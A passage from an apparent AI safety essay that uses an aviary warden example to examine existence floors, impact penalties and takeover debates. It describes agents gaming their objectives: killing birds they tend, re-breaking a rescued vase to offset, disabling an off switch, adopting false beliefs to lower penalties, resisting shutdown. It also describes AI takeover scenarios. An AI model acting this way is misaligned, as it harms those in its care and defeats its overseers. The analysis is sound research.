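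Natural deaths cause a different difficulty, because the requirement covers every course of events that can occur under the program, including those in which a bird dies of old age. A door that has stayed shut for years could still open, but a dead bird can't recover, so no program can pass if the model includes deaths that the warden can't prevent. The designer could leave such deaths out of the model, but the program would then have no plan for them. The designer could instead count an assumption as met if the bird thrives or has died naturally. The warden could then satisfy the assumption by neglecting a bird, if the model records the death as natural.

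The rule also lets the warden make a good outcome very unlikely. Suppose the warden puts the medicine behind a latch with ten keys, which opens only if the bird pecks six of them in the right order. A bird that pecks at random has a one-in-a-million chance on each try. At 720 tries a day, it would get its medicine about once every four years. The warden still obeys the rule, because after every history the bird could peck the right keys.

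Setting a deadline doesn't solve this. The assumption that the bird gets to the feeder every day remains achievable, since the bird could happen to peck the right keys every morning. Krishna and colleagues require their programs to leave the environment a way of meeting its assumptions at bounded intervals, but the bound can be any number of steps, and the way can be very improbable. To exclude the latch, a designer can put probabilities into the model and require, say, at least a 90 percent chance that the bird reaches the feeder each day. Another option is to penalize the controller for making states harder to reach.

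The software can prove that an outcome is possible in its model when it is impossible in reality. Majumdar and colleagues point out that their requirement assumes a "maximally flexible" environment. In the intended strategy for the maze, the robot waits in the lower middle cell while the obstacle heads for the upper right. If the obstacle first had to go back to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot would be in its way. The software missed this because its model did not include batteries. A warden could make the same mistake by moving the sick bird to a warm cage of its own. If warmth is enough for recovery in the model, the warden meets the requirement. But if birds of that species stop eating when they are alone, the warden has made recovery impossible, and the owner would not learn this from the proof.

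## Writing continued existence into the goal and saying which thing must continue

A warden can obey a rule that a bird's recovery must stay possible and still make recovery very unlikely. A more direct remedy is to write the birds' survival into the goal itself, a requirement called an existence floor. The designer has to decide how strongly it binds the warden and exactly what must survive.

### A reward for each living bird

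The mildest floor keeps the deduction of 1 for any day on which some bird is sick and adds a daily reward for each living bird. Suppose four birds are healthy and the fifth is incurably sick. If the reward is 0.5 per bird, the warden earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 a day with the fifth bird alive and 2 with it dead, so the warden kills it. If the reward is 1.5 per bird, the warden earns 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 a day with the fifth bird alive and 6 with it dead, so the warden keeps it alive. So far this works just like a daily penalty for a bird's absence.

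Penalizing absent birds and rewarding present ones have different effects once the warden can breed birds. The penalty is zero when all five birds are there, but the reward grows with every bird added. The deduction for sickness is 1 however many birds are sick, so at 0.5 per bird, a hundred sick birds earn the warden 49 a day and five healthy ones earn 2.5. If the designer deducts 1 for each sick bird instead, sick birds become a net loss, but the warden still gains by crowding the aviary with birds that are just well enough not to count as sick. Rewarding at most five birds removes the reason to breed a crowd.

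### A ban on killing

A hard constraint rules out every policy that kills a bird, and the warden picks the best of the rest, so no gain elsewhere can outweigh a killing. But if the ban covers only direct acts, the warden can still let a bird die by withholding its medicine, as it could under a one-off penalty for killing. It is also allowed to let a bird in incurable pain starve, but not to put the bird down quickly.

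The designer has to forbid killings rather than deaths, because birds die of old age and no policy could prevent every death. Even opening the aviary door has a tiny chance of killing a bird, so the designer has to limit the risk of killing rather than require certainty. Small daily risks add up. If the warden's acts may add a risk of 1 in 10,000 per bird per day, the chance that it kills at least one of the five birds within a year is about 17 percent. To keep the yearly chance to 1 percent, the daily limit has to be about 5.5 in a million per bird. The warden has no reason to stay below the limit, and it will take as much risk as the limit allows if doing so saves effort.

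### Absolute priority for survival

Some owners may want survival to come before everything else, with other aims only breaking ties. This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. A lexicographic utility is a list of utilities, and the agent prefers the option that scores higher on the first, using the second only to break ties.

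Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply this to AI systems that a human may want to shut down, putting obedience on the first level and the task on the second. In an ordinary utility, a bonus for obeying would have to exceed everything the system could gain by disobeying, which grows with the number of tasks it has left. If each task is worth 10 and the bonus is 25, the system obeys with two tasks left and resists with three. An infinite bonus would also fail, because adding 1 or 2 to infinity makes no difference, so good and bad ways of doing the task would score the same.

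This works because the system either obeys or doesn't, so many acts tie on the first level and the task decides among them. But survival is a probability, and two plans rarely give exactly the same one. Suppose a bird has a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying on a given day, and each hour the warden spends on guard halves that risk. After 20 hours the risk is about one in a billion. Another hour lowers it by about half a billionth, which outweighs any improvement in the birds' comfort. The warden therefore stands guard all 24 hours and never works on its second aim, their comfort. If keeping each bird alone in a padded box were very slightly safer, it would do that too.

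Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot whose top priority is "do not kill" might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

Reversing the order is worse. If the goal ranks the absence of suffering above survival, the warden kills all the birds, because only a dead bird is at no risk of suffering.

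A designer can keep survival first and still leave room for comfort by scoring only the risk above some limit:

first utility = −max(0, risk − limit)

All plans within the limit score 0, so they tie and the warden chooses the most comfortable one. If no plan is within the limit, perhaps because of an outbreak of disease, the warden chooses the plan that comes closest to it. A hard constraint would then leave the warden with no permitted plan.

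### Numbers or names

The simplest way to require survival is to set a minimum number, such as "at least five living birds". As with the goal of five healthy birds, the warden can meet this requirement by killing the sick bird and buying another. Doing so on the third day gives a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, which is better than −4.10 for a five-day cure, leaving aside the price of the bird. The warden could also hatch a replacement from an egg. The number of birds never falls below five, so even an enormous penalty for a shortfall wouldn't protect the sick bird. And whenever the aviary holds a sixth bird, the minimum gives the warden no reason to keep any particular bird alive.

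A floor on named individuals requires these five particular birds to stay alive. It rules out the swap as long as the owner can tell one bird from another over time. A leg ring isn't enough, because the warden can move it to a substitute. A DNA test would expose an unrelated bird but not a clone. Continuous video of each bird would expose either kind of substitute, unless the camera failed during the swap.

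The floor also has to allow for natural deaths, so the owner needs a way to tell them from killings. Counting deaths doesn't help much. Suppose each of the five birds has a 10 percent chance of dying naturally in a year. At least one will die in 41 percent of years, and two or more in 8 percent. A warden that killed one bird a year could go unnoticed for a long time unless a vet examined the bodies.

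Excusing natural deaths also makes vacuous satisfaction possible again. Once all five birds have died of old age, "every bird on the list that hasn't died naturally is alive" is true because no bird on the list fits that description. An owner who always wants birds in the aviary needs a goal that names the present birds, to protect them, and also sets a minimum number, so that birds that die are replaced.

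### Cohen on replacing what exists

Whether an owner should insist on names depends on whether a better bird can make up for the loss of this one. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2022) examines his argument. Cohen thinks that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as having had only the "instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value". This misjudges the kind of value the statue had, because it was valuable for its own sake. Frick similarly complains that utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being.

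Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just the value in them, but doubts that this gives us a reason to preserve them. Suppose you value a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is just as valuable. You may have little to regret, even though you never thought of the first dress as a mere means. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reports a similar example from Samuel Scheffler, in which a painter who cares about particular paintings, rather than the total value of art in the world, might still destroy one of her own works to make a new one.

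Cohen's principle also seems to cover too much. Nebel points out that we have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. The principle can even protect the wrong thing. If scholars had a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the lost original only by destroying the forgery, Cohen's principle would give them a reason to keep the forgery, because it exists, and no reason to recover the original. A list of names drawn up on the first day avoids this fault because it doesn't include a bird that the warden secretly swaps in later.

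Other versions of the view protect different birds. Scheffler holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value, which protects the owner's favourite but may not protect a bird nobody cares about. Nebel holds that we have reason to preserve a thing that matters for its own sake when being preserved is good for it. This protects the unloved bird, but not a bird in incurable pain that would be better off dead. Nebel's version suits the aviary best because it explains both why the birds aren't interchangeable and when the protection should end.

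Quigley bases the bias on attachment. We become attached to what we have, and a person who is always looking for something better may live less happily than one who is content. This is a good defence of an owner's loyalty to an old bird. The warden has no such reason of its own because it isn't attached to anything, so the designer would have to write the owner's attachments into the goal.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want to maximize value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A designer could do this by giving each existing bird a bonus that a newcomer lacks. If the bonus is worth 0.5 of health, the warden won't exchange a bird with health 0.9 for one with health 1, but it will exchange the fifth bird, because the gain of 0.8 exceeds the bonus. To protect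 that bird, the bonus would have to be above 0.8, almost the whole scale. Cohen argues only for a limited bias, which would prevent trivial upgrades but still let the warden replace the sickest birds, the ones it has most reason to replace.

### Keeping people, or something like them

The difference between numbers and names also matters in debates about whether a very capable AI would keep people alive. Some people hope it would do so because it wanted something that humans provide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, so it might seem that the AI would want to keep us. They reply in three steps:

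1. The AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a person.
2. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow required humans, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical possible. It could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones.
3. Letting those humans live freely would cost more than storing them cheaply, so it would probably farm them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with what farmers have done to chickens. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred some birds to lay faster and others to have breasts so large that they can't walk, and kept them in whatever conditions were cheapest. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same argument applies to xAI's plan to make an AI that cares about truth and curiosity. In their view, an AI will keep us alive and well only if it cares about us at least a little.

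The argument is convincing for goals that value people only for some feature they have. Such a goal at best sets a minimum number of people, and it allows the AI to replace them or keep them in misery. But the argument depends on the AI being able to make substitutes. While people remain the only source of what the AI wants, it has a reason to keep some of them alive, if not to treat them well.

People disagree about how much an AI would have to care about humans to keep them alive. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Even a faint preference for our survival could therefore outweigh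 the gain from killing us. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of causing billions of deaths, mainly because AI systems might fight over resources or kill people while seizing power.

Soares replies that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but could satisfy this preference with an optimized facsimile. He compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and end up altering it to stop wild animals from suffering. Christiano estimates that keeping the present population alive would take few of an AI's resources, but a slight preference would protect those people only if it were about them in particular. An AI that cared slightly about humans as a kind could use the same resources to create new ones.

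People also disagree about whether someone who is later restored or revived has died. Soares would still call it death if an AI destroyed everyone's bodies and something later restored them. A commenter on the same essay doesn't count it as killing if an AI freezes people's brains and revives them later. Anyone writing a goal that requires named people to continue existing would have to decide which of them is right.

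### Proposals for AI that cares

Two AI researchers suggested in 2025 that designers should directly aim to build AI that cares about others. Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, because a baby's influence over its mother is a rare case of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one. Ilya Sutskever proposed AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than AI that cares only about humans, since the AI would itself be sentient.

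Hinton's and Sutskever's proposals protect different things. A mother wouldn't exchange her child for a healthier one, so Hinton's comparison suggests protecting particular people. Mothers also overrule small children to keep them safe, so an AI of this kind might keep people alive against their will. Sutskever's proposal covers sentient beings as a kind. If AI systems can be sentient and need fewer resources than people do, an AI that wanted as much happy sentient life as possible could replace us with them. An AI that cared about each sentient being now alive would have a reason not to replace us.

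In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI that cared about people and enjoyed having them around wouldn't kill them, but he says nobody knows how to make such an AI. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a formula instead. Their robot tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. For each person and each possible goal, it estimates the probability V that the person would attain that goal if they pursued it. It then computes

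X = ΣV²

and the person's power is log₂ X, measured in bits. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has X = 4 and so 2 bits of power. With the settings from their experiment, the robot's reward at each moment is

−(Σ 1/X)^1.1

where the sum runs over all the people. Because of the 1/X, the people with the least power count most.

The paper doesn't score death separately, so a death's effect on the reward depends on whether the dead person stays in the sum. With five people, each with X = 4, the sum is 1.25 and the reward is −1.28. If one of them dies and stays in the sum, that person has only one possible outcome, so their X is 1 and the reward falls to −2.14. If the software drops the dead person from the sum, the reward rises to −1. If all five die and are dropped, the reward is 0, the highest possible.

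Heitzig and Potham's formula sums over a fixed set of people, so the dead still count and the robot loses reward by killing. But a programmer who computed the sum over people currently alive would give the robot a reason to kill everyone. A fixed set also leaves out people born later. If the designer adds them, each one lowers the reward, because 1/X is always positive, so the robot has a reason to prevent births.

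*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from a list of axioms. In this version, a goal is a condition of the world that can be met whether or not the person is alive, and every state of the world fulfils at least one possible goal. A dead person therefore never scores below 0 bits, and could score higher if the world happened to fulfil several of their possible goals. Both papers leave open who counts as human and how to handle changes in population.

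The measure protects people's last choices more firmly than the rest of their power. Suppose several people each have 1 bit, a single choice between two options. The 2026 paper proves that no gain to k of the others can make up for taking away one person's only choice, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

where ξ is a setting for how strongly the robot avoids inequality. In the reward above ξ is 1, which protects a person against gains to one other. Large enough gains to two others would outweigh the loss. To protect one person against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33.

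The robot may also force people to go on living. A person in a permanent coma has X = 1 in the 2025 paper, because staying alive is the only goal they can attain. The dead person above has the same score, so survival alone does not raise it. In one example, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. With typical settings, it does so only if the chance that the person takes the pill at any step is below about one in a million. Pain lowers the score only by reducing what a person can attain, so the robot could refuse the pill to someone in agony who had good reason to want it.

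Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small simulated grid. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Nobody in the simulation could die, so the test provides no evidence about whether the robot would eliminate a person.

### Checking each floor

The table shows what each floor permits when it is the only protection the birds or people have.

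| Floor | Removal | Replacement | Bare survival in misery | Forced survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each living bird | Yes, if sickness costs more than a life earns | Yes | Yes, if a life earns more than sickness costs | Yes, in the same case |
| Ban on killing | By neglect | After neglect | Yes | Yes, unless the bird dies of neglect |
| Absolute priority for the survival of these five birds | No | No | Yes | Yes |
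| At least five living birds | Of any surplus birds | Yes | Yes | Not of any particular bird |
| Five named birds, natural deaths excused | If a killing passes for a natural death | If a substitute passes for the original | Yes | Yes |
| Human power, with the dead still in the sum | If enough other people gain | No | Yes | Yes |

All six allow a bird to be alive but badly off, so the designer has to combine the floor with a reward for health. To avoid forcing a bird in incurable pain to stay alive, the designer can let a vet take it off the list. But the vet's decision can be rigged. A warden that gains when a bird comes off the list has a reason to make a bird seem worse off than it is, or to harm it.

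## Penalising changes to the world and what this does to removal

An existence floor protects only what its designer thought to name. A more general approach is to penalise the agent for changing the world, especially in ways that nobody can undo. Killing a bird is irreversible, so the penalty would give the warden a reason to spare the birds even if its goal didn't require them to live.

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot loses nothing by knocking the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then have to do the same for everything else in the room.

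Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discuss a goal much like the warden's. "Cure this person's cancer", they note, is compatible with killing her. They suggest giving the AI the utility

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much the impact matters. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that success can't make up for an enormous impact. R compares the world with the AI switched on to a world in which nobody managed to switch it on. Since every act moves some atoms, they propose comparing only broad quantities, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these values.

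An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these quantities, but a warden that killed five birds in a private aviary might disturb none. The penalty may not protect the cancer patient either, because if she would soon die of the disease anyway, killing her changes the future less than curing her does.

### Baselines and measures of deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide an impact penalty into two parts: a baseline, which is the state of the world that the software compares with the actual one, and a measure of deviation, d, which says how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

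task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where β is the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction from the start: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Inaction at each step: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest act.

Some effects take time to appear. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, even if it will later fall off and break. When the baseline is inaction at each step, the software therefore projects forward both the state after the agent's action and the state after inaction, assuming that the agent does nothing more, and compares the projections.

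The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

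Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. R(x; s) is γ to the power of the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s, or 0 if it can't get there. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach, however long that takes.

Attainable utility preservation, a method developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of n auxiliary rewards in place of states. It measures how much the agent has changed the most it could earn from each:

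d(x; b) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(x)|

where Vᵢ(x) is the highest return the agent could get from auxiliary reward i, starting from x. This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give a version that divides the total change by what the agent could attain after doing nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replace the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do other jobs later. A robot that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Each future task i consists of reaching some goal state. In an environment without chance events, the bonus is

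β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, mᵢ)

where F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ is the number of steps to its goal from the current state, and mᵢ is the number from the baseline state, which is inaction from the start. D is 1 at the end of an episode and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger of the two numbers, the agent gains nothing from being able to do a task that would have been impossible if it had done nothing. The resulting incentives are the same as those of relative reachability.

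Relative reachability has the odd effect of penalising each killing in a flock less than the one before. Suppose that nothing in the aviary can change except which of the five birds are alive, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible states. While all five are alive the warden can reach every state, and each death halves the number it can reach. Without discounting, d is 0.5 if the warden kills one bird, 0.75 if it kills two and 0.97 if it kills all five, so each killing adds half as much as the one before. A natural death also reduces what later killings add, so once one bird has died of old age, killing another adds only 0.25. If attainable utility preservation has one auxiliary reward for each bird's survival, it adds 0.2 for every killing, but the designer then has to specify each bird in the rewards.

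### The vase on the conveyor belt

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained an agent 20 times with each combination of baseline and measure, using whichever value of β performed best. They scaled the scores so that 1 stands for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

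In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent's only task is to reach a goal square. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it will be stuck forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

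| Gridworld | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

When the penalty compared the world with a baseline in which the agent had done nothing from the start, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in that baseline, so the agent kept losing reward for as long as the vase was intact. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. The penalty caused it, since an agent with no penalty almost always left the rescued vase alone.

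The other two baselines don't cause offsetting. The vase is intact in the starting state. With inaction at each step, doing nothing after the rescue leaves the vase intact, so putting it back counts as a new change.

Penalising changes from the starting state failed in the sushi gridworld. The agent took the sushi off the belt to stop a diner from eating it, which would have changed the world irreversibly. Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent departs from its default behaviour for some purpose other than its task.

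Offsetting also depends on the measure. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't penalise the rescue, because the agent could still put the vase back and so has lost no options. An agent trained with it left the vase alone. With inaction from the start as the baseline, every measure that counted gains as well as losses led to offsetting. But in a fourth gridworld, where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents with the same baseline did so under the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, and not under the versions that also counted gains.

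These are small, simple environments, and the software had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on a similar set. When the software calculated the bonus exactly, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. With an approximation suited to larger problems, the agent averaged 0.22 side effects per episode in the box task and 1.04 in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with 1 and 3 for an agent without the bonus. These tests didn't include the vase on the belt, although the method uses the baseline that had led to offsetting.

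### A healthy bird, a dying bird and a cured bird

The rescued vase corresponds to a sick bird that the warden has cured. The table shows what the warden has reason to do with each of three birds under each baseline.

| Bird | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Spare it | Spare it | Spare it |
| Will die without help | Save it | No reason to save it | No reason to save it |
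| Just cured, would otherwise have died | Keep it alive | Kill it or let it die | Keep it alive |

Let d be 1 on any day when the bird is alive but would be dead in the baseline, or the reverse, and 0 on other days. This is attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward for the bird's survival. Let β be 2 and γ be 0.9.

A healthy bird is alive in all three baselines. If the baseline is the starting state or inaction from the start, a warden that kills the bird is penalised 2 a day from the next day on, for a discounted total of 2 × 9 = 18. With inaction at each step, the warden is penalised only once, so the designer needs a larger β for the same protection. With inaction from the start, the protection lasts only as long as the bird would have lived if the warden had done nothing.

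Next, suppose a sick bird will die after two days without medicine, and the medicine takes five days to work. As before, the task reward is −1 for each day a bird is sick.

| What the warden does | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures it | −4.10 | −4.10 | −20.30 |
| Lets it die | −1.90 | −18.10 | −1.90 |
| Kills it | −1.00 | −19.00 | −2.80 |

If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the warden cures the bird. The incentive to interfere is useful here, but it would also give the warden a reason to hide a suffering bird from the vet. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the warden lets the bird die. This penalty stops the warden from killing the bird a day early, but it also adds a large penalty for curing it. Counting only losses removes the added penalty for curing, but the warden still does better by letting the bird die.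 A baseline of inaction at each step also gives the warden no reason to help, because the bird dies if the warden does nothing.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proved that in any environment where nothing happens by chance, no course of action earns a larger future-tasks bonus than doing nothing. They wanted this result because it rules out interference, but it also means that an agent gets no larger bonus for saving a dying bird than for letting it die.

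The owner could instead offer a large one-off reward for a cure, like the 50 points for rescuing the vase. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the bird is dead in the baseline, so once the warden has cured it and collected the reward, the warden loses 2 every day the bird lives. Keeping the bird alive returns −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, while killing it today returns −2, so the warden kills the bird it has just cured.

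Relative reachability weakens this incentive but doesn't always remove it. If the warden needs one day to kill the bird, the state in which the bird is dead has a reachability of 0.9 while the bird lives and 1 in the baseline. With only two states, d is (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05. That is enough to make the warden kill the bird if nothing in its reward favours keeping it alive. Without discounting, d is 0 and the incentive disappears.

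Penalising differences from the starting state protects a cured bird only if the measure of difference ignores illness. If the measure counts illness, the cured bird differs from the sick bird in the starting state, and the warden may have a reason to make the bird sick again.

### When doing nothing does harm

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that inaction isn't always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Likewise, if nobody else feeds the birds, all five starve when the warden does nothing. If the baseline is inaction from the start, even the healthy birds would be dead within days in that baseline, so the warden would lose reward by feeding them. If the baseline is inaction at each step, killing a bird that could survive three days without food changes only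 those three days, so it counts 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 times as much as killing a bird that can feed itself.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a sensible default, such as following the road for the car, though they say it is hard to define one that suits every task. For the warden, the default could be to feed all the birds and treat any that fall sick. A dying bird and a cured bird would then both be alive in the baseline, so the warden would have a reason to save the dying bird and keep the cured one. This solves all three cases, but only because the designer has described good care in the baseline, and the penalty no longer protects anything the designer forgot.

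### Whether an agent should ever undo its effects

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defend inaction from the start as a baseline because some offsetting is desirable. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With inaction at each step as the baseline, the agent loses reward for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. With inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent closes the door.

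One proposal for stopping the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt is to reward every state in which the vase is intact, instead of rewarding the rescue. In the aviary, the owner could pay the warden 3 for each day that the cured bird is alive and well. Keeping the bird then returns (3 − 2) / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and killing it today returns 1.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm. Second, many tasks have no state that marks their completion. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The second objection matters little for a warden, whose job is to look after the birds every day, but the other two apply. The reply also means giving up much of the original hope, because the bird's survival now depends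 on a reward and the penalty works against it.

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and the software compares each plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then close the door behind it but wouldn't try to reverse what it did long ago. The warden wouldn't try to undo a bird's cure from last month, but it might undo one from the current period.

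Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal for letting a low-impact AI do something useful suggests another remedy. They compare only worlds in which people announce that the task has succeeded. Suppose the sick bird has a one-in-ten chance of recovering by itself. The designer compares a world where the warden is on with one where it is off, given that the owner announces a recovery in both. The bird is alive in both, so killing it after the announcement counts as a large change. But the penalty doesn't cover worlds without an announcement, so it wouldn't restrain a warden whose medicine had failed.

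### The size of a change and its value

Lindner and colleagues also object that a penalty on the size of a change does not depend on whether the change is good or bad. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. In the aviary, a measure that counts both gains and losses can score saving a dying bird the same as killing a healthy one.

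The designer therefore has to decide which changes matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an extreme example from Armstrong, in which an AI works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing all humans would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. They still think people's views of impact are easier to learn than people's values, because people disagree less about what counts as a major change than about what is good. An owner and a vet who disagree about whether to put down a bird would still agree that it is a serious step.

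Lindner and colleagues propose using a high penalty as a signal to ask a human instead of deducting it from the reward. A warden that had to ask before killing a bird would leave the decision to the owner, who can tell a mercy killing from a convenient one. I would be cautious about relying on this alone, because letting a bird die counts as no change under either inaction baseline, so the warden would never ask about it.

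Capable agents can also remove things while keeping the penalty low. Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful agent can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to achieve many goals. If the warden can buy a similar bird tomorrow, killing the sick one makes hardly any states unreachable, unless the software distinguishes one bird from another. The choice between counting birds and identifying each one therefore comes up again in the list of states.

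Naiff and Goel also warn that the agent calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it can lower the penalty by adopting a false belief. If the baseline is inaction from the start, a warden that convinced itself all five birds were about to die anyway would calculate almost no impact from killing them.

### Setting the weight of the penalty

The fifth bird, as first described, stays alive but sick if the warden does nothing. So an impact penalty measured against inaction from the start works just like a daily penalty of β for the bird's absence. An owner who wants the warden to use a five-day cure but to put down an incurable bird must set β between 0.34 and 1.

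A designer who doesn't know these numbers has to search for the right weight. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could lower the weight in a million small steps without any effect, and that the next step could lead straight to dangerous behaviour. In some cases, no weight may be both safe and useful.

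### Tests on language-model agents

Few researchers have tested impact penalties on agents built from language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation in a text adventure game, and the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) penalised agents for doing each other favours that harmed an absent team, which cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent but made favours less common. Neither experiment tested whether a penalty stops an agent from removing the object of its own goal.

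Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a set of older gridworlds, including the box task. In that task, all four models they tested without further training scored lower on the hidden safety measure than on the reward they could observe. They report remedies such as prompts to explore more, but none of these is an impact penalty. Researchers could also try impact penalties on newer benchmarks, like those in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) and *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which record unwanted changes that agents make while completing a task, such as deleting unrelated files.

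Reachability and attainable utility are hard to use in practice because both require a model of which acts lead to which states. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write such world models from text descriptions. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 world models passed a check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference version's structure. The average agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a world model leaves out one of the birds, the penalty is the same whether that bird lives or dies.

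## Checking whether trained agents remove what they were meant to look after

A designer can write a sound goal, reward and penalty and still get an agent that removes what it was meant to look after. Training may not expose a loophole in the reward, or may produce habits that the reward doesn't explain. The designer therefore has to watch what the agent does. Most of the evidence so far comes from software, where researchers can count the missing files, tests and running services afterwards.

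### Programs evolved to pass tests

The earliest cases come from evolutionary computation, in which software makes random variants of a program, scores them and breeds new variants from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised them. Several are about evolving repairs for faulty programs.

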